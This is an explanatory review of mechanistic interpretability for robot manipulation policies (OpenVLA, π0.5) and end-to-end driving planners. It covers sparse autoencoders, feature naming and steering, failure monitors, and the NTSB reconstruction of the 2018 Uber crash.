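Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, but the policy has to keep track of six concepts: "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper near the bowl", "gripper closing next", "bowl grasped", "bowl lifted" and "arm going down next". There aren't enough coordinates to give each concept its own. The network can instead give each concept its own direction in the plane, with neighbouring directions 60 degrees apart:

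$$u_1=(1,\,0),\quad u_2=(0.5,\,0.87),\quad u_3=(-0.5,\,0.87),$$
$$u_4=(-1,\,0),\quad u_5=(-0.5,\,-0.87),\quad u_6=(0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The first coordinate is non-zero for every one of these concepts, so it has no single meaning. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*.

Superposition works only if few concepts are present at once. When the arm is approaching the bowl and the gripper is about to close, the activation is $u_1+u_3=(0.5,\,0.87)$. This equals $u_2$, so no later layer can distinguish it from "gripper near the bowl". A real layer with 4,096 coordinates can fit a very large number of directions that are almost perpendicular, and dozens of concepts can be present together with little confusion.

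### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a *code* with one number per feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues use, the encoder computes the code

$$z=\text{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies the direction $u_i$ of each feature by its number in the code and by a scale $\gamma_i$, then adds the results to a constant vector $c$:

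$$\hat{x}=c+\sum_i \gamma_i z_i u_i.$$

In the two-coordinate example, a suitable encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of the six directions and subtracts 0.5. If only "gripper closing next" is present, the activation is $u_3$ and the dot products are $(-0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,0.5,\,-0.5,\,-1)$. After the subtraction and the ReLU, the code is $(0,\,0,\,0.5,\,0,\,0,\,0)$. With $\gamma_3=2$, the decoder restores the concept to its full strength of 1. The subtraction removes the partial matches with neighbouring directions, which would otherwise make absent concepts appear present.

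Training finds the directions by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\gamma_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises codes in which many numbers are large. The SAE can keep both terms low by giving a recurring concept its own direction, since it can then rebuild that concept with a single number. A top-k rule can replace the second term. For example, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, keep the 100 largest of a code's 2,048 numbers and set the rest to zero.

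Ahmed and colleagues give an example code for the same six concepts, with the values $(0.8,\,0,\,1.2,\,0,\,0,\,0.5)$. They read it to mean that the arm is approaching the bowl and the policy is about to move it down and close the gripper, although the policy does not yet represent the gripper as near the bowl. Their method, MIND, uses much longer codes. For OpenVLA on LIBERO's Spatial suite, the code has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at each token.

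### Naming a feature and steering it

After training, a feature is only a direction with an index number. Researchers usually name it by looking at the frames where it is most active and writing down what those frames have in common. Swann and colleagues note that no theory guarantees that a feature corresponds to a single human concept, so researchers have to check each one.

A good name shows that the policy encodes the concept. To find out whether the policy uses it, researchers steer the feature while the robot runs. They do this in three ways:

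- Adding: Swann and colleagues add the same multiple of the feature's direction to every token.
- Clamping: Ahmed and colleagues hold the feature at 1.5 times the largest value it reached when they trained the SAE.
- Scaling: Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, multiply the feature's current value, so a factor of 0 removes it and any factor has no effect where the feature is off.

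If clamping the "arm going down next" feature sends the arm down, and clamping other features equally hard does not, the policy probably uses that feature to control the arm. The comparison matters because any large disturbance could change the arm's movement.

### General and memorised features

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on five layers of OpenVLA and on eight layers of π0.5, four in its vision-language model and four in its action expert. They used one version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO and another fine-tuned on DROID, a large set of demonstrations from varied real-world settings. At each timestep they averaged all the token vectors into one. Storing every token for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for their 2,000 DROID episodes.

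They examined 120 sampled features and could interpret 95, meaning that each one's activity consistently matched an event or something visible in the scene. An interpretable feature can still be *memorised*, their term for a feature tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. A *general* feature responds to the same kind of event across many episodes. One LIBERO feature, for instance, became active when the robot grasped an object and again when it put the object down.

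To sort thousands of features, they computed four quantities for each:

- coverage $c$, the share of episodes in which the feature comes on at all;
- onset count $\bar{o}$, how many times it switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active;
- magnitude $\bar{a}$, the average of its peak values in those episodes;
- run length $\bar{\ell}$, how long it stays on at a time, as a share of the episode.

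They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a classifier to them. For LIBERO it is

$$P(\text{general})=\sigma\big(-4.20+1.89\,\bar{o}+1.80\,c+0.52\,\bar{a}-0.36\,\bar{\ell}\big).$$

| Policy and data | Active features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal, layer 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 0.5% |
| π0.5, LIBERO, layer 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 1.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO, four layers | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
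| π0.5, DROID, layer 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 5.1% |
| π0.5, DROID, four layers | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |

The π0.5 rows cover the vision-language model only.

The formula gives higher scores to features that activate more than once per episode. Without the terms for magnitude and run length, a feature that activates twice in every episode scores about 0.80, while one that activates exactly once scores about 0.38 and is classified as memorised. Swann and colleagues found a LIBERO feature of this second kind, which marks the arm's starting position. It is classified as memorised even though it appears in 73% of episodes, whatever the scene or task.

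Features for particular objects have the same problem. One DROID feature activates when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid. But few episodes involve lids, and the feature stays on throughout those that do, so it also counts as memorised. A list of general features would leave it out, even though it would be useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a robot recognises lids.

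Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied fine-tuning data produces more general features. The table fits this, but its rows differ in more than the size and variety of the data. LIBERO and DROID have different scenes, action formats and episode lengths, and each has a classifier with its own weights. The OpenVLA row also uses a different policy. They describe its checkpoint as fine-tuned on the Spatial suite, yet they recorded activations on the Goal suite and say that this suite matches its training data.

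A comparison within DROID is fairer, though the effect is small. As fine-tuning went from 10,000 to 90,000 steps, the median $P(\text{general})$ in layer 5 fell from 0.190 to 0.181. The median was 0.206 for a version trained with knowledge insulation, a method that keeps the action expert from changing the vision-language model. Swann and colleagues call this weak support.

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) reuses the four quantities and adds three intended to detect information about the future. It compares seven policies, some of which learn to predict future scenes as well as actions, and reports the clearest predictive structure in a policy that predicts the next scene before outputting a movement. One added quantity measures how well a feature's direction matches later activations, but a feature that describes only the present could also score well on it if the scene changes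 slowly.

### Names that have to hold on unseen episodes

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low share of general features comes from how Swann and colleagues built and named them. MIND gives every token its own code, so features for image patches, words and upcoming actions stay separate. It also fixes the list of possible concepts before anyone looks at a feature. For a feature that fires on the set of vectors $F$, and a concept that is true on the set $X$, it computes

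$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap X|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap X|}{|X|}.$$

A feature can be named after a concept if its precision for that concept is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05, and it has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. The name must then meet the same thresholds on episodes not used to choose it, with firings from at least five of those episodes and no more than half from any one.

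Suppose a feature fires on 200 vectors, and "gripper closing next" is true for 190 of them. Its precision is 0.95. If the concept is true for 2,000 vectors, recall is only 0.095, but the feature still passes. The name is reliable when the feature is on, but the feature misses over 90% of the vectors where the concept is true. The feature being off is therefore poor evidence that the policy has failed to represent the concept.

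On OpenVLA, some feature names still applied both at unseen starting positions and on a task that Ahmed and colleagues had left out of the fitting. When they applied the same rule to individual neurons, raw coordinates, random directions, or an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy, no concept passed. On π0.5 in LIBERO, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates.

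They also tested π0.5 on a physical arm. In its vision-language model, 14 concepts had features that kept their names in a task with a pot and a stove, and 6 did in a cup-stacking task. A linear probe could read every concept on their list from the same activations, so the naming rule finds far fewer concepts than the policy encodes.

### Why the two studies disagree about general features

Averaging the tokens is the most obvious difference between the studies. It could easily hide a feature that is active on only one or two of several hundred tokens and that MIND would still find. But Swann and colleagues also tried SAEs that kept the words separate and used one averaged vector per camera. They found fewer than ten general features per layer, so separating the tokens may not be enough. However, those trials still averaged over image patches and used less data than the researchers thought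 necessary.

Naming explains less of the gap than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. Swann and colleagues called a feature general only if its pattern also appeared in held-out episodes, though Ahmed and colleagues object that nobody tested the feature names on episodes outside those inspected. Swann and colleagues judged this by eye and for a small number of features, so the objection is fair if it means that they did not measure how often a name was right.

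The two studies also use different standards. Many of MIND's concepts, such as "arm moves up next" or "gripper closes next", occur in almost every manipulation task. A policy that had memorised ten separate trajectories would still raise the arm and close the gripper in each of them. Features for these movements could therefore still match their labels on a new task even if the policy had learned nothing transferable about bowls or plates. The held-out task was also new only to MIND, because OpenVLA had trained on all ten tasks in the suite.

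Much of the remaining disagreement arises because MIND reports a count and Swann and colleagues report a share. On OpenVLA, MIND found 15 to 31 features per suite whose names for upcoming actions held at new starting positions, and 13 to 28 whose names for states did. That is at most 59 of 16,384 features, or less than 0.4%, which is close to the 0.5% that Swann and colleagues reported. MIND's count leaves out some groups, such as features for objects in individual image patches, so the true share is higher. Still, a policy can have dozens of useful general features while most of its dictionary is specific to particular scenes. Applying both rules to the same dictionary would settle more of the question, but neither study did this.

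### Detecting failures from named features

Ahmed and colleagues used the named features to detect failures while the robot was running. Their monitor records which features are on, how long they have been on recently, and how often they switch. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

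On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor that used named features scored 0.991 and the one that used the full activations scored 0.988. Their 95% intervals overlap almost completely, so neither was clearly better. The named features gave false alarms in about three of the 88 successful rollouts (3%) and the full activations in about five (6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the physical robot, both monitors scored between 0.60 and 0.74, with intervals that included chance level. Operators had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of each failure.

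This shows that the names lose little of the information needed to raise an alarm, but they are less useful for explaining one. A language model that diagnosed failures from the monitor's record identified the correct type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as many as a simple rule using the same record. As with a monitor built on probes, accurate detection does not show which concepts caused the movements.

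### What happens when researchers steer a feature

Swann and colleagues steered two general features of π0.5 in simulation, each on three tasks. One is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When they raised it, the arm went to the object and hovered there instead of picking it up. The other is active while the robot carries an object to its destination. When they raised it, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Both results match the features' names well, but they also found that many features with clear names had weak or unpredictable effects when steered.

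Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of clamping in OpenVLA for 14 combinations of a movement and a LIBERO suite, starting from six to eight positions in each suite. In 12 combinations, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from between 0.00 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00. In the 11 of these that were not rotations, the arm was 5 to 22 cm from its usual path after 20 steps. Random directions of the same size, and other features clamped to the same multiple, raised the share by at most 0.08.

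The exceptions were downward movements in two suites, where steering one feature raised the share from about 0.35 to only 0.68 in one suite and 0.54 in the other. When Ahmed and colleagues pushed along the sum of all the features with that name, the share rose to 1.00. The policy's command to move down seems to be spread over several features, so steering one of them understates its effect. But summing doesn't always help. For movement along $-x$, the negative direction of one horizontal axis, the share in the Spatial suite was 0.99 with one feature and 0.20 with the sum.

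π0.5 behaved differently. Clamping the feature named for movement along $+x$ reduced the share of $+x$ steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while random features left it at 0.48. Directions from supervised probes also pointed against the direction that would cause the movement. Jeong and colleagues' probes had the same problem. The name was accurate as a description of when the feature was on, but an engineer who relied on it to steer the arm would have moved it backwards.

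Steering can also show that a feature cannot affect the robot's actions. Swann and colleagues steered random features at the last layer of π0.5's vision-language model and saw no arm movement. Jin and colleagues explain that π0.5 discards this layer's final output before it reaches the action expert. The policy therefore can't use a feature found there, even if the feature encodes a concept perfectly.

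### Features that change when something happens

Jin and colleagues use events in the rollout to choose which features to test. A program first reduces the gripper's path to a few waypoints, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. It then groups similar waypoints from different rollouts by what the cameras show, the state of the arm, and how far the task has progressed. Features score highly if they spike, switch on or switch off at the events these waypoints mark. No one has to inspect the features individually, but the method misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

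They then removed the top features one at a time. The table shows average success rates in LIBERO, with ranges across the layers tested.

| Site | No edit | Changes at events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language model | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

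In OpenVLA, features tied to events mattered more than features that were very active. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly active feature made the robot fail, so these results provide little evidence about individual concepts. In π0.5's vision-language model, removing one feature hardly mattered, but the policy may still use what that feature encodes, because other features may carry the same information. Removing 16 random features at once from the first layer reduced success in the Goal suite from 98% to 8%.

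Two further checks suggest that the features are not very specific. Jin and colleagues picked OpenVLA features for an event in one task, then removed them during that task and during an unrelated one. Success fell by about 18 percentage points on the original task and 17 on the unrelated one. They also partly suppressed a feature in π0.5's action expert and compared the effect with that of equally large changes along other directions. Suppressing the feature reduced success from 99% to 77%. A change along a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, reduced it to 79.5%, and a change along a single raw coordinate reduced it to 83%. At this strength, no edit had a clear effect on OpenVLA.

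Measuring movement is more informative than counting failures. Increasing one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and a different feature in another task added 7.2 cm. All 50 rollouts succeeded, so counting failures would have missed these changes. However, the feature that added 6.1 cm came from the random sample rather than the ranking. In a later test, amplifying a ranked feature added only about 0.9 cm. Amplifying that feature did not make the robot lift the bowl higher when it received an unrelated instruction, so the feature seems to adjust a lift that is already under way.

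### Damage from writing the reconstruction back

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. On OpenVLA's Spatial suite, Ahmed and colleagues' SAE left about a fifth of the variance unexplained. If the missing part affects the robot's actions, the features only partly explain the policy.

Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with their reconstructions while the robot ran. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstructions captured 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. At the last layer, it fell to about 35%. π0.5 still succeeded in over 95% of rollouts at every layer they tested. They suggest that OpenVLA is more fragile because it chooses each part of a movement from 256 bins, so a small error can lead to the wrong bin. Failed rollouts typically ended with the arm almost still. The camera image then stopped changing, and nothing prompted the policy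 to move again.

The variance measure weights errors equally whether or not they affect the action, so a reconstruction can explain 99.9% of the variance and still lose the information the policy needs to move the arm. Grant and colleagues, whose SAE results a later section covers, also found that processing each token separately was essential for preserving the robot's actions.

Jin and colleagues avoid this damage when they steer. If $z$ is the code and $z'$ is the edited code, they change the activation $h$ to

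$$h'=h+\text{Dec}(z')-\text{Dec}(z),$$

where Dec is the decoder. This adds only the intended change and leaves the unexplained part of $h$ in place. It makes the steering test fairer, but it cannot reveal whether an important concept lies in the part that the SAE missed.

### Choosing directions by words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided training an SAE, which needs a lot of data. They used the feed-forward part of each layer, which adds up fixed vectors $w_i$ with weights that depend on the input:

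$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Each $w_i$ has the same format as the vectors that the model turns into words at its output. Häon and colleagues could therefore list the words that each vector makes more likely, and pick groups of vectors for words such as "fast", "slow" or "up". To steer the robot, they set the weights $f_i$ of the vectors in a group to a constant.

In simulation with OpenVLA, steering with the "fast" groups moved the arm about 28% further on average than steering with the "slow" groups. On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, steering with "low" gave the lowest path while the arm carried a toy, but "high" looked much like no steering. In the real-arm speed test, "slow" reduced the predicted movements and "fast" changed them little. The robot carried out only the unsteered movements in that test, so the results compare what the policy would have done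 with and without steering from the same images.

The demonstrations for these tasks deliberately varied height and speed without describing either in the instructions. The result for "slow" suggests that a link between a word and a way of moving can survive robot training. Häon and colleagues warn, however, that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. Jin and colleagues tried the method with colours, using π0.5 on a real arm with red and yellow chips. The "red" and "yellow" vectors did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips, and their effects overlapped with those of random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Jin and colleagues used a different policy and different concepts from the original study, so their result is not a failed replication of the speed and height findings, but it is a reason not to assume that the method works for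 visual concepts.

### Positions that spread over many features

Many robot concepts are continuous, and ordinary SAEs are poorly suited to these. If a policy encodes the position of a cup along a curve in activation space, an SAE may use one feature for the left edge of the table, another for the next few centimetres, and so on. Each feature would be on in only a few layouts. In a dataset where cups rarely move, such features could look memorised even if together they track the cup accurately. This may be another reason for the low share of general features, although nobody has measured how much it contributes. Concepts can also be spread across many features, as in MIND's monitor for π0.5, which used 4,425 named features from several layers for only 31 concepts.

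*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each single direction with a small block of directions, typically three. Feature $g$ then has a vector $z_g$ instead of one number, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_g z_g D_g,$$

where the rows of $D_g$ are the block's directions. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block can represent a value such as where the gripper is. A top-k rule keeps or removes whole blocks.

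The study trained blocks and ordinary SAEs on the same 52 million token activations from MolmoAct2, another VLA. In the steering test, two objects stood at opposite ends of a table and the instruction named one of them. The researchers looked for the smallest set of features that would redirect the first predicted movement to the other object, then tested that set in new scenes. They compared its effect with that of replacing the activations outright. "Recovery" is the share of the full replacement's effect that the selected features reproduced.

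| Tokens steered | Blocks needed | Recovery | SAE features needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action output | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The blocks needed fewer features for the noun and the image, but a block contains three numbers, while an SAE feature contains one. For the image, 20.4 blocks contain about 61 numbers, compared with about 36 for the SAE, which also recovered more of the effect. Blocks may well make continuous concepts easier to read, but these results do not show that they steer better. The strong SAE results suggest that small or averaged datasets may have weakened the results of earlier studies, although the different policy could also explain some of the improvement.

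### Motion is easier to confirm than vision

The image-patch test is the most direct evidence here that features of what the robot sees can change where it reaches, since the images and the instruction stayed the same. The test needed dozens of features, compared with one at the action output, which indicates why visual concepts are harder to isolate. It measured predicted movements, so it shows that the target changed but not that the robot completed a grasp.

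Most other steering results concern movement, partly because of what researchers chose to test. Jin and colleagues selected events from the gripper's path, and Ahmed and colleagues clamped only features for upcoming actions. In Jin and colleagues' coloured-chip study, suppressing some action-expert features left the arm further from the chips named in the instruction. The suppression could have disrupted the policy's use of colour or made its reaching less accurate.

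MIND did find visual features that closely match a nameable concept. One fires on image patches that show a basket, with a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 for guessing from the patch's position alone. This is good evidence that π0.5 encodes the basket separately from its usual place, but Ahmed and colleagues did not steer the feature. A direct test of whether π0.5 acts on this feature would turn it off at the patches that show the basket, turn it on at patches elsewhere in the image, and measure whether the arm carries its object to the new place.

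## Concepts in driving planners, tested on recorded roads

Engineers generally agree that a self-driving car should stop at a red light because the light is red, so driving is a good case for checking whether a network's features match the intended concepts. Traffic lights and signs are also common in driving data. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found at least one in 65% of the scenes in a NAVSIM test set and in about 59% of those in nuScenes, another driving dataset. But public datasets rarely label lights and signs, so researchers testing for "red light" usually have to make the labels or the images themselves.

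### The object log of the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle's modular system logged the class and predicted path of each object it detected. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board used this log to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash for their official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

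| Seconds before impact | Logged class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
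| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane if it was a vehicle. The system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. As a result, the planner received a series of apparently new objects that stood still or moved along the next lane, and never one crossing the road.

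The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking by one second to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor, so the changing classes only partly explain the crash.

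The log also shows that the car slowed from 44.6 to 43.2 mph between 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact for a right turn on its planned route. An observer could easily mistake this slowing for an early reaction to the pedestrian.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, the system classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because several things had changed, the simulation does not isolate the effect of any one repair. The log also does not show why the classifier kept changing its output. Investigators could find that out only by examining the perception program.

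### Planners that score candidate paths

An end-to-end planner keeps no such list of objects. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GTRS, whose scoring network takes one wide image joined from the front, front-left and front-right cameras. The network scores 8,192 fixed candidate paths and 100 more that a separate network generates for the scene. If GTRS hit a pedestrian, engineers could look up the collision score of the chosen path, but they would find no entry such as "bicycle, stationary" to explain that score.

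Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, describe a planner that refines its candidates over several rounds and gives each one a single overall score. Both planners learn to predict how a path would score on the NAVSIM benchmark. The basic NAVSIM score is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a path that leaves the road scores zero. Losing 0.1 of progress lowers the score by at most about 0.04. An extended version, EPDMS, adds more sub-scores, including traffic-light compliance, driving direction and lane keeping. GTRS has a separate output, called a scoring head, for each sub-score.

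### From features to separate scores

Motzkus and Bernhard looked for concepts in both planners by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the vector the network computes for each candidate path just before scoring it. The SAEs encode each path separately, so a feature can be active for a path that comes up close behind a lorry and inactive for one that stops earlier.

For GTRS they chose an SAE with 256 features, 64 of which are active at a time. They preferred it partly because individual features closely tracked the car's speed, acceleration and route command. These quantities make an SAE easy to check because the planner receives them as inputs, but an SAE that separates them well may not separate visual concepts equally well.

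They named features from the scenes where each was most active, and used relevance propagation to calculate how much each contributed to the score of the chosen path. Continuing the calculation from a single feature down to the pixels gives a heatmap for that feature alone. In one scene where the planner chose to go straight, a feature for the yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but had negative relevance. The planner had encoded the markings, but they lowered the score of going straight.

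Two other features in this scene highlight the car ahead, one on the left side of the input image and one on the right. Motzkus and Bernhard treat the two sides as different moments in time and suggest that the features distinguish between them. That interpretation is doubtful because Li and colleagues describe the image as a set of camera views with no earlier frame. Unless the tested version differed, the features more likely distinguish where a car appears in the image.

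The next step was to find out which features affect which sub-score. For a feature with value $z_i$ and average value $\bar z_i$, the question is how much the sub-score $f_h$ would change if the feature were at its average. Testing this directly takes a separate calculation for every feature in every scene. *Attribution patching* estimates all the answers together from the gradient:

$$f_h(z)-f_h(z\text{ with }z_i=\bar z_i)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i).$$

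Suppose a "car ahead" feature has a value of 4 in one scene and 1 on average, and the gradient of the progress score with respect to that feature is −0.1. Multiplying the difference of 3 by the gradient gives −0.3, so the feature is estimated to lower the progress score by 0.3 from what it would be at the feature's average value.

The estimate assumes the score changes linearly, which can be badly wrong. If a sub-score equals $z_i/2$ up to a maximum of 1, it is flat at $z_i=4$. The gradient there is zero, so the estimate is also zero, but setting the feature to 1 would halve the score.

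Motzkus and Bernhard therefore use the estimate only to shortlist features. They then set each shortlisted feature to its average, recompute the scores, and record the average size of the change. This exact patching corrects overestimates but cannot recover a feature the gradient missed. Finally, they discard every link weaker than a chosen fraction of the strongest link to the same scoring head. The remaining links form a *circuit*, a map from features to sub-scores.

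### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this procedure to a group of GTRS features that are active when another vehicle is directly ahead. These features influenced every sub-score. For paths likely to hit the vehicle, their influence on the collision scores was much larger, as the engineers would want. But one of them, feature 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. They attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a close car ahead often means a queue at a light.

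The patching is good evidence that the traffic-light score uses this feature, because only the feature changed. It is weaker evidence about how much the planner relies on other cars at traffic lights. The circuit comes from the ten scenes in which each feature was most active, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary traffic. The rule for discarding links compares each link only with the strongest link to the same head, so every head keeps at least one link even if no feature affects it much. If feature 58 lowers every candidate's total score by the same amount, the planner still picks the same path.

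The name "car ahead" is uncertain too, because scenes with a close car ahead often contain an intersection, and the feature may respond partly to the intersection. Engineers could learn more from scenes that have a red light or a car ahead, but not both. If GTRS gives a high traffic-light score to a path that runs a red light on an empty road and a low score to a path that follows a car through a green light, it is probably relying on the car.

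The traffic-light head's concepts are harder to find because the head predicts the absence of a violation. It outputs its maximum when a scene contains no traffic light, so its highest-scoring scenes reveal little about what it detects. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the lowest-scoring scenes and suggest that future planners score violations directly.

### iPad's unused rear camera

In a simpler test with a clearer result, Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's image from iPad's input. The features from which the planner computes its scores did not change, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. The rear camera therefore could not have affected which path the planner chose, at least in the scenes tested.

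They suggest that the training data gave the planner no reason to use the rear camera, and that other planners trained on NAVSIM may ignore it as well. iPad's design could also explain why the planner ignores this camera. According to Guo and colleagues, the planner collects image information only around points on its candidate paths, and only from cameras that have those points in view. When a car drives forwards, its paths lie ahead of it, so the planner may never sample the rear image. In that case, adding recordings of cars approaching from behind would not help unless the engineers also changed the design.

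### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by switching features off. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The table shows results for GTRS, with the SAE inserted, before and after they set the three features to zero in every scene.

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
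|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The edited planner made less progress but had fewer collisions and left the road less often, which raised its score under the NAVSIM formula. It also scored higher than the original planner without an SAE (0.524).

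Some of that gain could come from the SAE itself rather than from removing those particular features. With a larger SAE of 1,024 features and nothing switched off, the planner scored 0.552, and with one of 128 features it scored 0.418. Rewriting the activations can therefore change the score considerably on its own. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report results for switching off three random features, a comparison that would help separate the two effects.

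They also do not identify a concept for any of the three features. The experiment shows that suppressing these features made the planner more cautious, but not that the planner had been relying on the wrong thing. It also does not settle the question about traffic lights, because the planner already complied with them almost perfectly and its compliance hardly changed.

### How much of the planner's activity depends on the image

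Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner that is easier to study and trained it on Waymo's open driving data. Its inputs are one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route command (left, straight or right). The motion and the command enter as a single vector, and four layers add information from the image to it. The planner uses the result to generate 50 candidate paths and select one.

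They trained an SAE with 384 features on this vector after each layer and analysed the SAE from the last layer. Many of its features fell into four groups, with features in the same group tending to be active together. The most active group identified the route command with 98.3% accuracy, but the command is one of the planner's inputs, so this result provides little evidence about vision.

To separate the effects of the inputs, they ran each of 9,000 images with all three route commands and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs and their interactions. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other, for example when a red light switches a feature on only if the car is moving.

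| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image interacting with route, motion or both | 18.5% |
| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route interacting with motion | 16.9% |

About a third of the variation therefore involves the image, so the features are not just copies of the other inputs. The shares depend on the conditions the researchers chose. With only one motion history, the share for motion would have been zero and the other shares larger. The image's share also covers everything that differs between images, including the weather and the shape of the road, so it does not measure how much the planner relies on traffic lights.

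### Turning a green light red

Gagvani and colleagues ran a more specific test by editing the images. An object detector listed the objects in each scene, a vision-language model proposed one change from a fixed list, and an image-editing model made the change. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. The edits turned a green light red in 193 images, added a pedestrian in 145, and added a stop sign in 46. They then reran the planner on each edited image with the same motion history and route command.

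In one example, turning the light red changed the planner's chosen path from driving on to a full stop. The edit comes close to changing only the intended concept, provided it leaves the surrounding traffic as it was. The study gives examples of the effect but does not report how many of the 193 edits made the planner stop, which would probably be the most useful number for an engineer.

If a feature rises when the light turns red, and the planner brakes because of that feature, then raising it by hand should also increase braking. For the study's main comparison, Gagvani and colleagues selected the features that responded most to edits introducing red lights, stop signs or pedestrians. They compared each feature's response to the edit with the effect on braking of changing that feature by hand. The response and the effect had the same direction in 61% of cases, and their correlation was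 $r=0.172$.

This relationship is weak, since a feature's response to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking (the correlation squared is 0.03). If one feature's response is one standard deviation stronger than another's, a linear fit predicts that its effect on braking is only 0.17 standard deviations larger. With fewer than about 130 independent data points, a correlation of this size would not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

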